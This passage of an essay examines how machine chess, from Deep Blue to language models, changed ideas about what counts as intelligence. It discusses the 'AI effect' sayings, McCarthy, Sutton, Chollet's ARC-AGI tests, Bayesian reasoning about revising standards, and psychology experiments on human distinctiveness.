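Deep Blue was strong at chess and could do nothing else. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can handle many kinds of task but have generally been weak at chess. One exception was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, which played surprisingly well for a system that nobody had built for chess. When Ruoss and colleagues gave it the moves of a game in standard notation, it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the team's puzzles. They left out GPT-4, which was more capable in most other ways, because the researcher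 Nicholas Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves.

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions, held a chess exhibition for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and guessed that o3 played at about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. A guess from a few games is not comparable with a Lichess rating, but it suggests that o3 was no better at chess than the older GPT-3.5 model, and possibly worse. In 1997 McDermott had complained that Deep Blue could not talk about a game afterwards. OpenAI's o3 could talk about chess at length, but a decent club player would have expected to beat it.

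In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* still listed o3 as the best reasoning model at chess, and reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The ranking was based on the 2025 exhibition, so it is poor evidence about the stronger models released since.

The type of network also does not explain the weakness. The searchless program that reached 2895 is a transformer too, and a small one compared with chatbots, but its designers trained it on 15 billion evaluated chess moves. A language model that can run programs can also beat any human player by letting Stockfish choose its moves. Anyone who claims that language models will never play chess well therefore has to specify whether the models may use a chess engine, just as the freestyle tournaments had to specify whether players could.

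## How did the chess result change what researchers count as intelligence?

By the time Deep Blue won in 1997, several leading AI researchers had already stopped treating strong chess as a sign of intelligence. John McCarthy was already disappointed with brute-force chess programs in 1978, when he paid David Levy for their bet. The main change after Deep Blue's win was that researchers gave less weight to a system's skill at a hard task and more to what it could do outside that task and how it had acquired the skill.

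### Explaining a machine away

Turing expected people to discount machines they understood. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes the last section of his 1948 report, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", where he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had "found out the rules of its behaviour".

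Those two people may share a standard and differ only in what they know. Suppose a spectator in 1997 took Deep Blue's quiet bishop move for insight, then learned that the machine had spent fifteen minutes searching. She might decide that there had been no insight, or that insight is sometimes what a long search looks like from outside. Turing's remark suggests that the first reaction will be more common, but it gives no reason to think that reaction is right.

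According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until the second half of 1949. Two of his critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, were then unimpressed by chess because it follows rules, and insisted on mastery of language instead. His 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was partly a concession to them. The objection to chess was therefore not new in 1997, since some critics had made it before Shannon published his paper on how to program the game.

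### Where the sayings came from

Researchers have complained about the AI effect in many similar sayings, which writers often misquote or credit to the wrong person. Garson O'Toole (2024) dated more than a dozen versions in *Quote*, a post to an American Dialect Society mailing list. The table gives some of them and adds Larry Tesler's own account of his saying.

| Date | Saying | Credited to | What it describes |
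|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Tesler, by himself | What people mean by intelligence |
| 1971 | AI is a name for problems we cannot yet solve properly by computer (paraphrased) | Bertram Raphael, by Donald Michie | The name of a research field |
| 1979 | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Tesler, by Douglas Hofstadter | The name of a research field |
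| 1982 | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Nobody | The effect of understanding a program |
| 1988 | "If it works, it isn't AI" | Edward Feigenbaum | The effect of success |
| 2011 | "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | McCarthy, by Bertrand Meyer | The effect of success |

Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early text editors, corrected Hofstadter's wording in his online *CV*, writing that he had said "intelligence", not "artificial intelligence". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence. Hofstadter's familiar version loses this point, because it could mean only that researchers work on unsolved problems. Tesler's date for the remark is his own estimate, and the earliest use of the corrected wording on O'Toole's list is from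 2017, when Kasparov credited it to Tesler.

The saying attributed to McCarthy is less well sourced. Three well-known books on AI rely on a 2012 article for it, and the earliest source O'Toole found dates from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may also have coined the phrase "AI effect", but the evidence is thin. Wikipedia's *AI effect* reports that Edward Geist credits him with it.

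Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the field's founders, wrote the most quoted description of the effect in 1979. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, she wrote, "a chorus of critics" replied that it was not thinking. Her examples were playing good checkers and solving simple informal problems, and she did not name any of the critics in the passage. She also described an "odd paradox", that successful AI programs were soon absorbed into the fields that used them. O'Toole gives the example of software for symbolic algebra, which began as AI and became part of the study of algorithms. Researchers can classify it that way without denying that algebra takes intelligence.

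Several people who knew how chess programs worked, including McCarthy and Levy, discounted them before the programs started winning. If success were what led people to discount the programs, they should have done so only after the wins began. For researchers, then, the chess record fits Turing's explanation, which is based on understanding, better than the popular sayings about success.

It also counts against a claim in Krašovec (2025), *The AI effect today*, that people deny a machine's intelligence only after it has succeeded. Krašovec argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they can't easily credit a machine with one and not the other, and they deny it both. That may describe John Searle's reaction to Deep Blue, but it doesn't fit McCarthy, whose complaint was about method. Krašovec's own definition of intelligence requires autonomous decisions and excludes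 early AI programs because they applied preset rules. Deep Blue would probably not count either, since its designers set most of its evaluation by hand.

People now use the old sayings in arguments about language models. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes a dinner at which Aleks Jakulin said the new models impressed him but were clearly not intelligent. His remark reminded the writer of the saying in the title. That saying would be a fair reply only if Jakulin had once accepted the same abilities as proof of intelligence, and we cannot tell from the anecdote whether he had.

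McCorduck thought the argument over whether machines think had largely ended. In the FAQ for the 25th anniversary edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck (2004) called what AI programs do a form of thinking, though mostly unlike human thinking. Elsewhere she wrote that the real issue was the "social, not scientific" definition of the word, and that people had stopped asking whether machines think because the answer had become "Of course". Turing had predicted in 1950 that ordinary usage would change in this way by the end of the century. The quarrels over Deep Blue suggest that it had changed less than McCorduck thought.

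### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified spending expensive computer time on chess by calling the game the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists use Drosophila, a fruit fly, to study inheritance because it is simple to keep and what they learn from it applies to other animals. Chess was supposed to serve AI in the same way.

In a draft paper dedicated to Kronrod's memory, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business. He repeated the complaint in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a month after Deep Blue's win, writing that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila". He wrote that they would have learned something but would mainly have had very fast flies.

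He named three things that human players do and that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess:

- People consider only promising moves, as programs did before programmers turned to brute force.
- People notice that a move which failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this. Its successors rejected the same moves millions of times.
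- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each separately and then consider how they interact.

McCarthy illustrated the third with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well on it as on a normal board, while the programs of 1997 would have too many moves to consider to search deeply. He also thought dividing the board was "absolutely necessary" in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, although its designers had not written a procedure for dividing the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar. McCarthy had hoped researchers would first work out how people do it, but they did not have to.

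He wanted tournaments to admit only programs with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on a standard personal computer, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. The searchless chess network of 2024 shows that such a limit does not cover computing done before the game. The network needs very little computing during play, but only because it learned from answers Stockfish had already calculated.

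McCarthy held the same standard in 1997 as in 1978. He still wanted an intelligent program, and he wrote that programmers had substituted "computer power for thought". But his position is awkward because he is now credited with the complaint that nobody calls AI by its name once it works, and he was among those who thought Deep Blue had little to do with intelligence, even though it worked.

McCarthy blamed a fixation on tournaments. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) asked why researchers had become fixated. Part of his answer is that minimax suited them. It was easy to program, and in 1976 a complete chess program fitted into 1,024 bytes on a home computer. Programmers could change one part without breaking the rest, and a faster computer made any such program stronger. Ensmenger calls this improvement linear, which overstates it, because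 each extra ply multiplies the work. But the improvement was dependable, as it was in few other areas of AI.

Ensmenger also points to the culture of chess. Players had already developed a notation, a large library of recorded games, a rating system and a tournament circuit. Researchers could use these to show measurable progress every year, which was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding. Go had equally exact rules, but few people outside Asia played it. Ensmenger thinks choosing Go would have taken research in a different direction, because a Go position has too many legal moves for deep search to work well.

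He is convincing about computer chess, where programmers had almost abandoned Shannon's selective strategy by the late 1970s. He has less evidence for his larger claim that deep search overshadowed other approaches across AI. He himself mentions expert systems and statistical methods, which worked quite differently. McCarthy recalled telling an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns. The official asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" in his dissertation. If other funders felt the same, chess can't have taken much money from the rest of the field.

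Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess never moved on to new kinds of research, unlike fruit-fly research, which went from mapping chromosomes to studying whole populations. That was a fair judgement in 2011. After AlphaZero, Kasparov argued in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018) that chess was still useful for studying cognition. Later studies looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network and taught some of its ideas to grandmasters. These studies are much closer to what Kronrod had in mind than the matches of the 1990s were.

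### Why perception turned out to be harder

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been improving their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us although they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

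In its matches against the world champion, Deep Blue chose its own moves, but one of its designers had to sit at the board and move the pieces.

The title of *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, suggests that an animal can behave intelligently without being able to do anything like chess. According to Ensmenger, Brooks thought that the field's obsession with games mattered more than which game it chose, and that researchers should turn from machines that manipulate symbols to machines that interact with the physical world. He built robots from simple layers that connected sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot did not need a full internal map, because it could keep sensing its surroundings.

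Both men wrote before Deep Blue existed, so neither was trying to belittle its win. Their evidence was that game programs were improving much faster than robots. Evolution may explain this, but another, simpler reason is that a chess program receives a complete and exact description of the position, while a robot has to work out what is in front of it from noisy measurements. Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap, and programs have since learned to recognise faces and speech, so the paradox does not mean that machines cannot perceive.

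Some researchers still think intelligence needs a body. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), a review by a psychologist and an independent researcher, concluded that chatbots' remaining limitations came from lacking a body and, apparently, awareness. In the late 1990s, researchers also adopted a physical goal to follow chess, which McCorduck describes as a team of robots that could beat the human World Cup champions at soccer within fifty years. Supporters of the new goal agreed that machines had already won at chess, so they were not revising the old one.

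### Computing power and built-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked at the same history as McCarthy and drew nearly the opposite lesson. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a problem. Chess was one of his main examples. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov, and Sutton thought they should have learned from the result.

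Sutton's reasoning depends on the falling price of computing. Adding expert knowledge to a program usually helps at once, so researchers feel that they are making progress. But the knowledge takes work to extend, and it can make the program too complicated to benefit from faster machines. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use any amount of it eventually perform better. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. He wanted researchers to build systems that discover things for themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

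The chess evidence for this is good but mixed. Belle's win over the selective program Chaos supports it, and so does AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton's essay suggests, because its designers and several grandmasters gave it so much chess knowledge. Stockfish, the top-rated program in April 2026, scores positions with a network that learned from data, but programmers wrote the rules for which lines it searches less deeply. They test each change over thousands of games. Human ideas have remained useful in chess where programmers could test them on that scale.

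Sutton was giving advice on how to build AI, not proposing a new test of intelligence. His lesson still affects the standard because it removes a reason for discounting Deep Blue. McCarthy thought that if a champion program needed millions of times as much calculation as a person, this showed how little researchers understood about intelligence. If Sutton is right, machines will become intelligent through large amounts of calculation, so relying on it is not a flaw in a method.

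### Skill and what it took to get it

François Chollet, a French software engineer then working at Google, made the most direct proposal for a new standard. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much knowledge and practice went into the skill. A system with unlimited training data, or enough rules written by its designers, can reach almost any level of skill at one task and still be unable to do anything else.

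Suppose two people reach a chess rating of 1600. Ana has played 300 games and worked out most of what she knows. Ben has played 30,000 games and memorised openings with a coach. Their ratings are the same, so a match between them would probably be close. But if both started to learn an unfamiliar game, Ana would be the better bet, because she got further on less. Chollet defined intelligence as this kind of efficiency in acquiring skills, measured over a range of tasks. Leaving out the technical detail, his formula is

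intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from anything the system has prepared for. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions has perfect skill, but no position is new to it, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both zero. If Ana and Ben are equally skilled and face equally new positions, but Ben has a hundred times Ana's combined knowledge and practice, Ana scores a hundred times as high. Nobody can calculate real scores this way, because Chollet measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest program that could produce them, and no general method can find that length.

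According to Pothos and Widdows, the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in 1943 between fluid ability, which people use on new problems with little help from what they know, and crystallised ability, such as vocabulary. A chess rating mixes the two. This matters less in people, because nobody can play millions of games, and someone who becomes a master in a few years must have learned quickly. AlphaZero, however, played tens of millions of training games, and Deep Blue got most of its chess knowledge from its designers. Good chess could therefore be fair evidence of ability in a person and poor evidence in a machine without anyone applying a double standard.

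Chollet's definition is still open to objection. A surgeon who needed fifteen years to become excellent is not obviously less intelligent than a quick learner who stopped at average. People also inherit a great deal from evolution, and any comparison with a machine depends on how much of it one counts. Chollet dealt with this second problem by making his test explicitly human. It assumes only knowledge that he believed people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical.

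### The ARC-AGI tests

That test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later became known as ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid in each pair might show green outlines, and the second might show the same outlines filled with yellow. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers keep some tasks secret, so practice should help much less than it does in chess.

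| Version | Released | What changed | Early machine scores | Later machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest | 76% to 88% for a version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Several rules may interact, or depend on context | Low single digits for the best general models | About 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
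| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Small games without instructions replace the grid puzzles | Below 1% for leading general models | |

The two figures for o3 differ because OpenAI used about 172 times as much computing for the higher one. That difference matters under Chollet's definition, as does OpenAI's inclusion of many of the public practice tasks in the model's training. From the second version of the test on, the organisers published the cost per task next to the score. Chollet still called the o3 result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he wrote that he did not think o3 had general intelligence and that a harder version of the test was coming.

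In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People who had never seen the games could finish them. The score depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with people, so a machine that wins with far more actions gets little credit, and a score below 1% does not mean that it failed at everything. That score is for the models of March 2026 and does not show what the much stronger models released since then can do.

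The dates suggest that the organisers did not create the second and third versions of the test in response to a machine's success. The scores alone could give that impression, since the leading models fell from high marks to almost nothing on each new version. But Chollet listed weaknesses in the first version in his 2019 paper and said that he meant to refine it. The organisers were already preparing the second version when o3 passed the first, and they showed early games from the third in July 2025, when the best general models still scored below 20% on the second. They also left the earlier results standing, including o3's pass.

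The test's name has caused some of the suspicion, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and suggests that a machine that passes has it. Chollet's paper also presented the test as a measure of human-like fluid intelligence, but he did not promise in 2019 that passing would show general intelligence. In December 2024 he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A machine could meet that condition. But he stated it in the same article that reported o3's score, and it has no fixed pass mark, so an imaginative critic could keep devising new tests for a long time.

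## Is it bias or learning to revise a test after a machine passes it?

In their review of intelligence research, Pothos and Widdows suggest two reasons why people might replace a test that a machine has passed. They may be unfairly changing the standard so that they can keep feeling superior, or they may have learned something about intelligence. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because people reject the test in both cases. It helps to work out first how much a machine's success should change a reasonable person's mind.

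### What a narrow champion refutes

Suppose someone believed before 1997 that whatever plays champion chess is generally intelligent, which is close to what Hofstadter thought in 1979. After Deep Blue's win, this person faces three statements that cannot all be true:

- Whatever plays champion chess is generally intelligent.
- Deep Blue plays champion chess.
- Deep Blue is not generally intelligent.

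The match result is evidence that Deep Blue played at champion level. But the machine lacked general intelligence, the ability to handle many unlike tasks, since it could not play checkers. The old belief that champion-level chess requires general intelligence must therefore be wrong, and dropping it is ordinary logic.

This reasoning depends on evidence that the machine is narrow. Someone could also drop the old belief by arguing that Deep Blue cannot be intelligent because no machine can be. That argument is a bad reason to drop it, because it would also rule out a machine that played champion chess and ran a hospital.

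Simon could also go on saying that Deep Blue thought, despite its narrowness, because he counted selective search as thinking and never made general intelligence a condition.

### How far the belief should fall

Few people are completely certain of a belief like this. Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a less certain person should change her mind. Let N be the claim that champion chess needs general intelligence, and let E be the appearance of a champion program that can do nothing else. Then

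P(N given E) = P(N) × P(E given N) ÷ [P(N) × P(E given N) + P(not N) × P(E given not N)]

Suppose she is 80% sure of N. If N is true, there should be no narrow champion, but she allows a 0.01 chance of seeming to see one, because the match might be a fluke or a person might be helping the machine. If N is false, a narrow champion is possible, though programmers may not have managed to build one yet, so she puts the chance at 0.3. Her new belief in N should be

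0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.008 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.12

A machine's win alone has moved her from fairly sure that chess needs general intelligence to fairly sure that it doesn't. On her figures, any smaller change would be a mistake, though an onlooker could easily take it for moving the goalposts.

The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them:

| Belief in N beforehand | Chance of E if N is true | Chance of E if N is false | Belief in N afterwards |
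|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

A spectator who seriously suspected human help in the 1997 match might have used the figures in the second row, and could reasonably have kept the old belief for a while. Someone who started out 99% sure of N would also still lean towards it after one narrow champion. A second champion, if it were independent evidence, would lower their probability for N to about 0.10.

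Bayes's rule also limits how a sceptic can revise her estimate. Her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she gives a machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent and thinks it equally likely to win or lose a match. If a loss would lower her estimate to 5%, a win must raise it to 15%. So she can't count losses as evidence against machine intelligence and treat wins as irrelevant.

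Everybody knew before the match that Deep Blue only played chess. A sceptic who took this into account would have put its chance of general intelligence near zero, and neither result would have changed her estimate much. The match could still test her view of chess. If she thought champion play needed general intelligence, she should have predicted that Deep Blue would lose, and dropped that view when it won.

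### What being wrong about chess costs

The sceptic's belief about chess presumably came from a general sense of which tasks need intelligence, and the chess result is evidence about that sense too. Suppose she started out 75% sure that her sense was good, meaning right about 90% of tasks, and allowed a 25% chance that it was no better than tossing a coin. Her confidence in any one claim would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.8, the figure she started with for chess. Once she accepts that she was wrong about chess, the chance that her sense is good falls to

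0.75 × 0.1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.375

If she has only the same sense to go on, her confidence that Go needs general intelligence should be 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.65. If she is wrong about Go too, her confidence about the next task should start at about 0.54. She can reasonably move from one task to another, but not with the same 80% confidence each time.

Her mistake about chess counts for less if she can explain why chess misled her and the next task is different in that respect. She might say that a machine could master chess without wider abilities because chess has exact rules, hides nothing from the players and ends in a clear result. But Go has all of these features too, so anyone who gave this explanation in 1997 should have expected a narrow machine to master Go eventually.

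Optimists such as Newell, Shaw and Simon tied chess to the core of the intellect in 1958. Once machines had mastered the game, people who shared that view should also have become less sure that success at the next hard task would reveal how the mind works.

### Does it matter how the machine does it?

Many people objected to Deep Blue's method, which was to examine more than a hundred million positions a second. Deep Blue's lack of other abilities doesn't justify that objection, because a machine with many abilities might use the same method for all of them. To justify it, critics need a reason to think that two machines could get the same results but differ in intelligence.

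The philosopher Ned Block gave such a reason in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defined psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it". Behaviourism, the opposing view, holds that intelligence consists in behaving in certain ways, or being disposed to. To argue against behaviourism, Block had to describe a machine that was not intelligent but matched an intelligent person both in what it did and in what it would have done in other circumstances.

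Block's machine holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types its second line. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. Its replies are always sensible, but it only looks them up. He thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

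Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If a person could type any of a million sentences at each turn, a conversation with twenty such turns could go 10^120 ways, the same as Shannon's figure for the number of possible chess games. In 1950 Shannon had mentioned a similar device for chess, a dictionary with the right move for each of roughly 10^43 positions, and called it impractical. A small part of this dictionary now exists as tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces. A program that uses them plays those endings perfectly without working anything out. A person who found equally good moves would be showing remarkable skill, even though the results would be the same.

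People have also mistakenly credited much cruder machines with intelligence. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that conversed using scripted prompts. The tendency to imagine intelligence in a program's behaviour is now called the ELIZA effect, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* treats the AI effect as its counterpart. Someone who credits ELIZA with understanding and changes their mind after reading the script has corrected a mistake. So discounting a machine after learning how it works is sometimes right, although Turing's remark about the "temptation to imagine intelligence" might suggest otherwise.

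*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, and that its internal process is not what matters. One could support this reply by pointing out that the programmers finished the list before the conversation began, so a questioner could discover that the machine cannot talk sensibly about this morning's news or a cup on the table in front of it. Block's defender could add entries for every possible news story and view of the table. The list would be even more absurdly long, but the machine's behaviour would again match an intelligent speaker's, so this reply works only against the simpler machine.

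A behaviourist would do better to concede Block's view of what intelligence is and argue that good behaviour is still good evidence of it. The machine Block describes cannot exist, so anything that converses well for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies. The strength of the evidence depends on how else the same behaviour could be produced, and for chess nobody knew that in 1950. Over the next fifty years, programmers found that deep search with a fairly simple evaluation function was enough to play well. That discovery about chess is a respectable reason to trust the game less as a test of intelligence.

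But Block's argument does not show that Deep Blue was unintelligent. Outside its opening book, the machine had to work out moves in positions nobody had prepared for it. Sceptics may object to how it did so, but they need a further argument that searching shows as little intelligence as looking up an answer. Pothos and Widdows doubt that brute force is the real objection. They describe the brain as a product of brute force too, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years optimising it, and they think people refuse to call Deep Blue intelligent mainly because it excels in a single domain. That objection is easier to defend, and even a behaviourist can make it, because a narrow machine behaves differently from a generally intelligent one when given another task.

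### Four marks of an unfair shift

A change of standard deserves suspicion when it has these four marks:

1. **The same person made both claims.** Otherwise there may only be two people who disagree.
2. **That person called the old test sufficient.** Saying that a thinking machine would have to play good chess is different from saying that a machine which plays good chess must be thinking. Only the second statement commits the speaker to accepting a winner.
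3. **The person gives no reason for the change that is independent of the machine's success.** "It can't mean much if a computer can do it" is not an independent reason.
4. **The person names no new test in advance.** Someone who will not say what would count next can reject every result after seeing it.

A reason for revising the test is independent of the machine's success if it would apply equally to a machine that had failed, or to a person. Narrowness is such a reason, because Deep Blue would have been just as narrow if it had lost. So is the objection that a machine looked up its answers, if the critic would also think less of a student who did the same. The critic may discover the reason by studying the machine that won, as long as the reason is not simply that it won.

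One mark alone is weak evidence. Hofstadter shows the first two, since in 1996 he openly withdrew his 1979 view of champion programs. But a decade of improvement in narrow programs had given him an independent reason to withdraw it. He did less well on the fourth mark, because he pointed to music and literature without saying what a machine would have to compose or write.

The Winograd schema challenge of 2012, which Pothos and Widdows describe, was a test that anyone could check. Its designers chose questions that were easy for people but hard for the programs of the time. One question states that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and asks what is too big. By 2020 several systems had passed the challenge. A critic who had called it a sufficient test of machine intelligence in 2012 would have had to accept the result or explain what was wrong with the test.

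Some people can't name a new test because they think no performance would be enough. Searle holds this view about consciousness, and it is consistent. But anyone who holds it must also stop citing machines' failures as evidence, since if performance can never show understanding, it can't show a lack of it either.

### Making one sceptic out of many

Most accusations of moving the goalposts fail because they attribute different people's claims to a single sceptic who keeps changing the standard. In the case of chess, this imaginary sceptic is often given first the views of optimists such as Newell, Shaw and Simon, and then those of critics in the line of Jefferson and Polanyi, who were dismissing chess as a test as early as 1949.

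A group of critics can seem to change its standard even if none of its members do. In a hypothetical group of 100 critics of machine intelligence, 40 would accept champion chess as proof, 35 would accept good translation, and 25 would accept only consciousness. At first the most common complaint is that machines can't play champion chess. When a machine does, the first 40 stop objecting, and the most common complaint among the 60 who still object is about translation. After a machine translates well, only the 25 who require consciousness still object. A journalist who interviewed critics at each stage would report that "they" had demanded chess, then translation, then consciousness, even though each critic kept the same standard throughout and 75 of them accepted a machine that met it.

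Using "we" for everybody invites the same confusion. Pothos and Widdows write that "we move the goal posts" each time a machine passes a test, and that flawless conversation or translation would have been an unquestioned sign of intelligence until computers managed it. They name nobody who accepted either test and later rejected it. Their claim may be true of general opinion, which is enough for the AI effect, but it doesn't show that any particular person moved the goal posts.

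*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) also speaks of "our" ideal, but suggests an explanation that requires neither bias nor a discovery about a test. It argues that machines constantly displace our ideal of exceptional behaviour, so intelligence often seems to be whatever they can't yet do. Similarly, a speed that amazed railway passengers in 1850 is slow today, though "fast" still means fast compared with what is usual. If "intelligent" partly means exceptional, a skill will stop earning the word once every phone has it, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. This would be a problem for AI researchers, because building machines that imitate intelligence would keep changing what counts as intelligent.

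### Do people shift their standards in experiments?

Experiments can avoid the composite sceptic by randomly assigning people to read about machines or about something else. If the groups are large enough, they should start with similar opinions, so a difference between them afterwards is probably due to what they read.

In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) reported a preliminary study in which a machine's defeat of a human Go champion threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. They then ran four more studies. Participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than others to see traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, and to rate people above machines on them. Those who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in reasoning valued these other traits more. Cha and colleagues call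 this social creativity, a term from social psychology for protecting a group's standing by choosing a different basis of comparison.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford University, ran the best-known experiments, published in 2023. Lee Simmons describes their design in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (2023), written for Stanford's business school. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and doing computations. The other ten are distinctive of people, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. In a survey that confirmed this division, 200 people saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

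About 800 other people then read an article. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin had also predicted lower ratings for shared attributes such as logic, but did not find them.

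The project had five studies and 5,111 participants. One study tested whether the effect came merely from thinking of something non-human as a person, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a further study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Simmons gives the direction of the difference in the main experiment but not its size. With about 400 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so the effect could be reliable but small.

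Santoro and Monin named their result the AI effect, a phrase that usually means people think less of an ability once machines have it. Their participants instead thought more of other things, and no less of logic. A chess fan who reacted like this in 1997 would have decided that humour and friendship matter more than she had realised, without thinking any less of chess. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, and something can be a sign of intelligence without being essential to being human.

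Another limit is that participants read the articles in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, as Santoro and Monin note in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing as more news of AI advances came out. But he and Santoro also suggest in the summary that people who routinely use such tools may no longer feel threatened by them.

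Two years later, a team at Beijing Normal University did find the drop that Santoro and Monin had expected. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with 920 Chinese participants. They studied agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, including planning and communicating. Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and others read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans".

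The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The values for the second and third experiments are calculated from the averages and spreads that Xu and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Participants | Groups compared | Average ratings of agency | Cohen's d |
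|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 in three groups | Advanced robots, nothing to read | 4.65, 5.01 | 0.46 |
| 1 | The same | Advanced robots, primitive robots | 4.65, 5.20 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 350 | Advanced robots, primitive robots | 4.85, 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 330 | Robots' agency like ours, robots' agency unlike ours | 4.63, 4.84 | 0.23 |

In Xu and colleagues' second and third experiments, ratings for the capacity to feel stayed above 6 and did not differ between the groups.

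These are respectable effects, but the rating scale makes them hard to interpret. It ran from robots to humans, so a participant who learned that robots can plan and converse had a good reason to move her rating towards the middle even if she valued planning in people as much as before. The averages also stayed above the midpoint of 4 in every group, so people still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

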